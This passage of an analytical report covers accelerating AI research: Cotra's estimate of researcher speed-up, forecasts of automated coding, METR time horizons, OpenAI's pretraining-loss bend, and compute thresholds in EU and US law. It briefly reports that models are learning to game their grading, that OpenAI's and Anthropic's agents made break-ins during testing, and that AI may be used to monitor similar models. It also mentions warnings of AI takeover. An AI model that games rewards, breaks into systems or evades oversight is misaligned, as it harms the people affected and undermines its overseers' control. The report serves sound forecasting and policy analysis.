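The condition about further acceleration also depends on forecasting. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A steeper trend across several models would support the condition, while a one-time jump from larger models would count against it. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible, but the material Anthropic removed includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

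Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, so it had about two years of warning. The threshold was probably crossed between mid-July and November 2026, though there is some chance that it has not been crossed yet. Either way, this is sooner than some close observers expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

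### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra also concludes that a doubling of progress would mean AI is speeding up the people doing the research by far more than a factor of two, and perhaps by about ten.

Her argument starts by dividing progress into two parts. Training compute grows at a rate c, and software, meaning better algorithms and model designs, improves at a rate s. If both rates are measured in doublings per year, they can be added, and ordinary progress is c + s. To double the total while compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve at a new rate, s′:

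c + s′ = 2(c + s)

s′ = 2s + c

Dividing by s shows that software progress must speed up by a factor of 2 + c/s. This factor is 2.5 if c is half of s and 3 if they are equal. Anthropic's example is the second case, since a 27-fold improvement in methods is three triplings instead of one.

The next step concerns what researchers need to improve software. They need their own labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, using a standard formula from economics known as Cobb-Douglas:

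software progress ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

If experiment compute stays on its usual path, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so making it 2.5 times faster takes 2.5², or about 6 times, as much effective labour. Because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra widens the software speed-up to between 2 and 3 times, which takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

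Cotra then adjusts for ideas becoming harder to find. As an invented example, suppose that each year's worth of ordinary progress raises the labour needed to keep up the pace by 50%, and that hiring normally supplies exactly that. After six months at triple speed, researchers have made 18 months' worth of ordinary progress, so they need 1.84 times as much labour as at the start, but hiring has supplied only 1.22 times as much. AI has to supply the remaining factor of about 1.5, which raises the required speed-up from 9 to about 13.5. Cotra's own adjustment is smaller, from a range of 4 to 9 to roughly 10.

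Cotra defines a tenfold speed-up as researchers getting through ten days of work, including thinking and reading, in one day. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less than this, because they would have to coordinate and some of their work would overlap.

The algebra is sound, but the result changes a great deal with the inputs. The size of the overall speed-up matters most.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed, before ideas get harder |
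|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers' models included) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times (AI's contribution alone) | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| 2 times (METR's central estimate) | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times (would not surprise METR) | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, which gives some support to the assumption that compute stayed on its earlier trend. But compute for experiments is a separate input. If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute relative to the earlier trend, a threefold gain in software would have required 4.5 times as much labour instead of 9 times as much.

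The square root is harder to defend because nobody has measured it well. If labour mattered more than experiments, and progress rose with labour to the power of 0.7, doubling progress would take only 3.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. With a power of 0.3, it would take 21 to 39 times as much. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If experiments were a hard limit, progress could not double without more computing power unless AI also made the experiments more productive.

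The tenfold figure also depends on how much of a researcher's work AI can speed up. If coding took half the day and AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would work only twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, everything that AI doesn't accelerate, including deciding what to try next, can take at most a tenth of the original working time. Researchers can partly get round this limit by changing how they work, for example by testing 20 ideas instead of thinking hard about which two to test. This matches what one researcher told METR, although many of the extra experiments may be worth little.

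Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a more formal survey in February. The polls also measured how fast people felt they worked, which can rise a lot without making training runs any shorter.

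Cotra's general point still holds under these changes, since researchers speed up by more than overall progress does in every row of the table. The figure of ten is much less certain. Someone who finds it implausible has reason to think that the overall speed-up is less than two, or that AI accounts for less of it than METR guesses.

### What the policy requires now

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its two promises to delay depend on what competitors have built and how safely they are working. The policy instead lists what the company plans to do at this point, without setting deadlines:

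- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff or by models;
- test its models systematically for dangerous goals, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounties;
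- publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one external review.

The logging plan responds to a risk that Anthropic described to investors. As AI does more of the work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people find them difficult to understand and control. Using AI to read the logs helps with the volume, but it relies on models to report misconduct by similar models.

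Anthropic's rule, read literally, requires the company to commission a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only once a particular model has crossed this threshold. In November, the company declared the threshold met because of models it expected to build, but judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, so the duty may not apply yet. The planned review in the list above does not have this condition.

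When a full review does happen, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it. Anthropic can withhold material from them only for legal reasons, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The trust must approve the reviewers, and they may not have a financial interest in the company. These terms are better than those of METR's assessment, in which Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

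Anthropic's next risk report is due by about February 2027. The public should learn more quickly if the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has publicly analysed, because it must then publish an analysis within 30 days. The determination must be about a specific model, so a forecast about future models does not trigger the 30-day deadline.

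Investors heard about the threshold first because they were about to buy shares. A week after declaring the threshold met, Anthropic published terms for selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of about $58 billion to $64 billion (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Without the share sale, Anthropic could have followed its policy and waited until its next risk report to disclose the news.

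The policy does not require Anthropic to notify any government when it meets this threshold. The company promises to identify the most worrying routes to novel biological and chemical weapons and share recommendations with policymakers, but it makes no equivalent promise about AI research. Laws such as California's may require more, and Anthropic deals with those duties in separate documents.

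## Full automation of AI research

Anthropic declared that its AI research threshold had been met because it expected the pace of progress to double, but said that its latest model was not close to replacing its researchers. People at the leading companies still choose what to investigate and judge the results. Forecasters have separate milestones for when AI takes over that work too, and in November 2026 some moved their dates earlier by a year or more.

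### What would count as full automation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, defines the most widely used milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). *Research acceleration* (2026) describes two goals that OpenAI has set.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Make all of the company's human researchers unnecessary too |
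| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI's research intern (September 2026) | Carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher (goal: March 2028) | Advance research on deep learning and alignment under human supervision |

An automated coder sets up experiments faster but may have poor research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human in the field in research taste. At that point, by the project's definition, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Outsiders can't observe that preference, so people may still disagree afterwards about when it happened.

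OpenAI's goal is easier to reach because a system that still needs supervision would satisfy it. The company says it met the intern goal on time, but even if it also meets the 2028 goal on time, a superhuman AI researcher could still be some way off. Anthropic's policy comes closer to the stricter milestone by describing models that could take over the work of all its research staff at a competitive cost.

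Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

### Time horizon

Most of these forecasts have relied on one measurement, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it, using a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, then gives the same tasks to models. If a model solves 90% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, half of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take a day, its 50% time horizon is two hours, even if it finishes each task in a few minutes.

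The measure made progress easy to compare across years. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

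In January, METR (2026) published a list of common misreadings of time horizons. People cannot hand over every two-hour task to an AI with a two-hour horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also vary by subject, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks.

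By then the test was also running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were long enough to help measure it.

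At one doubling every four months, going from 8.5 hours to 55 takes nearly 11 months, so the test could no longer distinguish between models separated by that much progress.

METR can't easily fix this by adding longer tasks. It has to pay skilled people to attempt each one, and a commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* writes that collecting an incomplete set of human completion times for two earlier groups of tasks took several researcher-years. Most jobs longer than 16 hours also depend on colleagues or earlier work, so a self-contained version would be less realistic. METR still tests new models, but the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

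### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The simplest forecast extends the time horizon trend until it reaches a length that seems to require full automation of coding. The AI Futures model elaborates on this:

1. It combines training compute and better methods into one quantity, effective compute.
2. It estimates how time horizon has grown with effective compute, and extends that relationship to longer tasks.
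3. The forecaster chooses a time horizon at which AI could replace the whole coding staff. The extended trend then gives the effective compute required.
4. It projects the company's compute and research staff, allowing growth to slow as chips, money, energy or recruits run short.
5. It adds the work done by AI. Better models speed up software research, which brings the next models sooner, but limited compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas reduce the gain.
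6. It repeats the calculation many times with different values, which turns a single date into a range with probabilities.

A similar calculation covers the step from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher, with research taste as the main factor.

The project says that only some of the values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The third step relies heavily on these guesses. Kokotajlo was unsure whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years at 80% success. The second step requires a guess about whether doublings will get faster, which they must for AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length.

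An invented example shows how much these guesses matter. Suppose the horizon is eight hours today and the next doubling will take four months.

| Horizon needed to replace the coders | If every doubling takes four months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 128 hours (about three working weeks) | 16 months | 14 months |
| 16,384 hours (about eight working years) | 44 months | 27 months |

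With the accelerating doublings in the right-hand column, the horizon would reach 100 working years after about 31 months, only four months after it reaches eight working years, and would become infinite after 40 months. METR notes that changing only the value that controls this acceleration can move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, which reduced its dependence on time horizon.

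### Later dates, then earlier ones

The project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors thought this timeline was plausible, but their median forecasts were for later dates, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
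| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, a more demanding version of the automated coder | 2027 in the scenario; 2030 for Lifland |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 for Kokotajlo; mid-2032 for Lifland |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo; a similar shift for Lifland |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 for all the authors |

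The forecast moved to later dates in December 2025 mostly because the model changed. With each version's median values, a superhuman coder arrived in December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it had automated coding. The old version had ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error that exaggerated the early speed-up. Three other changes added about a year each: new estimates of how time horizons would grow, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments.

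By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder more than a year earlier. The larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old pace. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. If METR is right, the December correction went too far on this point, although it did fix a real error.

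Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways, all assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
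| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share sources. Much of the data comes from a single company, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than anything else.

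The last method also assumes that the model was sound and an unlikely outcome occurred, because it keeps only the runs that match the new estimate. But an outcome that the model considered very unlikely is evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the matching runs may not predict the next year well. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but could not reach a firm conclusion. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May produced later dates.

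They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development. He also asked why forecasters had needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months about their own pace.

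Anyone who planned around a forecast's median would have started preparing far too late. An institution that needed 30 months to prepare and used Lifland's December 2025 median for automated coding would have started work at the beginning of 2030. The same forecast gave a 10% chance of automated coding by mid-2027, and an institution that took that possibility seriously would have had to start immediately.

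### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI has begun publishing a more direct measure of how often its agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates success rates for tasks of different lengths, based on how long each would take a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures.

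| Tasks that would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real tasks from OpenAI's own research, so they are more relevant than a benchmark. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed over the period, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing.

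Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A company can't replace its coding staff with agents that fail three times in four at an essential kind of coding. In OpenAI's earlier data, from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once, and agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

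OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up in return for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is far below the tenfold speed-up of researchers that Cotra inferred for Anthropic. A gap this large is a reason to doubt the higher figure, although the companies differ and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues.

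In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights into pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

Anthropic, using a different measure, reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, and people still led most of the work. Some of the ratings behind these figures came from Claude itself.

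### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where N is the number of pieces of text and p is the probability the model gave to each one that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

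In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of OpenAI's own code. He argued that developers should compare their models on this measure and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines and found a sharp bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after it. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it.

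Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss normally takes much more compute than the last. But OpenAI's models are not necessarily becoming more useful seven times as fast, because loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to reason through problems and use tools. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Models improved enormously in those years, so loss failed to reflect most of that progress, and it may now overstate progress.

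The LessWrong user gw (2026) also offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the bend in similar terms. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas the fast decline should continue if AI is finding the improvements. The few models released since February aren't enough to settle the question. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

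The Epoch Capabilities Index and another broad index show no matching break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. This ability affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss.

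Anthropic published its own loss curve the day before. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss an excellent research tool but listed drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Curves from more companies would help show whether the bend reflects a general change in AI research or OpenAI recovering from its own delay.

### Christiano's warning and the case for slower progress

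Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, was known for arguing that the transition to superintelligence would be gradual, but he now holds one of the most urgent views. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano said AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, warned that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

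A takeover requires more than automated research. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Someone could accept that AI will soon automate research and still doubt that it will seize control, or expect slower automation and still think the training problem is serious.

Sceptics of rapid progress argue first that experiments need computing power. AI can suggest a thousand ideas overnight, but a company can test only as many as its chips allow, and some improvements appear only in large tests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behaved this way, some of the progress credited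 to better ideas would come from larger computers, and AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not reproduce it.

Davidson accepts the point but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure the progress of their methods every few months, too short a time for compute growth to distort the result much. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

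Research judgement may be a tighter limit. Once AI has automated coding, better code adds less and less, and progress depends on choosing good experiments. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures model, improvements in research taste alone did not usually set off an intelligence explosion. With the median values, each doubling of AI's contribution took 20% longer than the one before, although the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. So even forecasters known for predicting early dates thought at the time that a company would probably need more compute or other advances to keep accelerating.

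Most of the evidence for rapid progress also comes from tasks with clear goals and results that a computer can check. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, which may raise scores more than it raises ability in open-ended research. OpenAI's delegation figures are less open to this objection because they come from real work, but researchers still chose the tasks and set the goals.

These limits give more reason to expect a delay between automated coding and a superhuman AI researcher than to doubt that coding will be automated. They also may not last, since a model that chose experiments better would need fewer chips to make the same progress.

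### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI have missed in both directions.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, 1988: human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010 | It did not arrive, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040 | Too early |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022: about a 2% chance (proven forecasters) or 9% (experts) that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 | Too late |
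| *AI 2027*, April 2025: 85% on a software engineering benchmark by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | Too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |

The olympiad result could have been bad luck, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But most biosecurity specialists also expected AI to match a top team of virologists years later than it did, which suggests they too underestimated how quickly AI would master difficult tests.

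People who follow AI closely have made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Greenblatt thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, was under five hours. Then some of the same observers expected a slowdown too soon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, reasoning that companies could not keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning at the same rate. METR instead found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

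In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measure with the timetable in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data had raised this to about 75%. The result depends on how they combine the measures, and the median for individual predictions was 84%. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

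A critic quoted at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure relied mainly on benchmarks and data centre construction. Progress had reached only 17% of the prediction for how much AI speeds up research, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which reflects useful work, had since overtaken the forecast.

By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that the speed-up from AI was ahead of the scenario. Part of the change since the February grade is probably real, because AI did much more of the companies' research by autumn than it had in the winter, but part may come from poor measurement. The February grade relied on estimates of the speed-up that the group had already revised downwards, while the November grade relied on METR's guess about how much of one company's acceleration came from AI.

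## Training compute as a legal threshold

Companies test a model to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, but testing can take weeks and still leave the answer in doubt. Lawmakers wanted a rule they could write into a statute, and most chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that they all tie their duties to this number.

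A developer can calculate it in advance. For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that training adjusts and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the same figure from Meta's own report. Meta could have done this sum before training began.

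A law based on compute can apply before there is a model to test. California's SB 53 (text reproduced by CounselStack) covers a developer that has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the law's threshold. The EU's AI Act (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires a developer to notify the authorities within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold or learning that a model will reach it.

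Compute had also tracked capability fairly well, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that models have become more capable as training compute has increased. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that an imperfect proxy can be easier to administer than a direct measure of ability, and more predictable for the companies it affects. A regulator and a developer could disagree about whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon, but they should calculate roughly the same number of training operations.

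### What each limit triggers

| Measure | Limit (operations) | What exceeding it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce severe risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025 |
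| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Reports on new models and on safety incidents; a published safety framework if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 |

The European limit was low enough to cover an existing model, GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The American order set its main limit at nearly five times that amount, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. The order also set a limit for biology a thousand times lower than its main one, in recognition that a small specialised model could be dangerous too. None of the three later laws in the table has a separate limit for biology.

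Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made a similar point in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that also used 10^26. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could falsely reassure people while smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but required much less of developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026, likewise found that the most demanding state bills failed, while the more modest ones that became law matched what the industry already did. Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

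### Europe's timetable

The European Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and had no category for general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on the compute limit in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4 exceeded it.

| Date | Step | Leading models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
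| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| December 2026 | Formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly planned | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

The Commission could not enforce the duties until 41 months after a model first crossed the limit. Models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but not to GPT-5, which came out five days after the duties began.

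In November 2025, the Commission also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Those duties depend on what a system is used for, regardless of its training compute. The proposal did not change the dates for the largest general-purpose models.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first major test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In October, the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's reporting as described in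 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has officially said only that it is assessing the replies.

The dispute is over whether the Act covers what the companies were doing, and neither is likely to win by arguing about the size of its models. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers questioned whether the Act reaches that far. A compute threshold determines which models the law applies to, but the law is least clear about the stage before release, when these incidents happened.

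### How a fixed number ages

Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. If an ability takes 10^25 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it takes

10^25 ÷ r^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^25 floating-point operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A developer could then build an equally capable model with about a ninth of the compute at which the EU's threshold applies.

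Published estimates of r differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a newer figure of 3.22 from Gundlach and colleagues. They measured how fast the price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell for open-weight models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Their figure is based on the cost of running models, so it is only an indirect guide to the cost of training them. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60.

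| Yearly fall in compute needed | What takes 10^25 today, after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold (low end of the 90% interval for the newer figure) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 64 months |
| 2.7-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 28 months |
| 3.22-fold (newer figure) | 9.6 × 10^23 | 24 months |
| 6.75-fold (high end of the same interval) | 2.2 × 10^23 | 14 months |
| 60-fold (highest cited estimate) | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

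The last column shows how long it would take for an ability that now requires ten times the legal compute limit to require less than the limit. At the newer rate, that takes two years, but the evidence is also consistent with 14 months or with more than five years. A legislature setting a limit for the next decade can't tell from these estimates how often it will have to revise that limit.

GPT-4's level of ability was above the EU's compute limit when negotiators set it, but a model well below the limit has since surpassed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, and it did better than the original GPT-4 on common tests. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated total, which means the compute needed for that level of performance fell about 2.9-fold a year. One unusually efficient model is not a trend,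 but V3 used only a third of the compute set as the EU's limit and came out eight months before the duties attached to that limit began.

The limits may age more slowly than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help much more at large scale: the move to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. On this account, developers with small computing budgets, whom a compute limit doesn't cover, gained much less than the averages suggest. The result rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments. Direct comparisons between models don't settle the matter either, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a very wide range of results when comparing earlier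 models with later ones that matched them using less compute.

Regulators can respond to more efficient training by lowering the compute limit for companies that use large data centres, which are easy to find. *The Closing Window* points out that if efficiency keeps improving, dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that people could train them on small clusters nobody monitors. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough, and no limit on compute would then be practical.

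A fixed limit also covers more models as training compute grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose biggest model took 10^24 operations would pass 10^25 in less than a year and a half. Its new model might be well behind the leaders by then, yet would carry the same legal presumption as theirs. The limit can be both too high to catch capable, efficient models and too low to exclude ordinary ones, and raising or lowering it makes one of these errors worse.

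### Compute spent after training

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about three times as many as training GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier. Its abilities had grown far more than that. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 was below the American laws' threshold of 10^26, even though it was OpenAI's flagship model.

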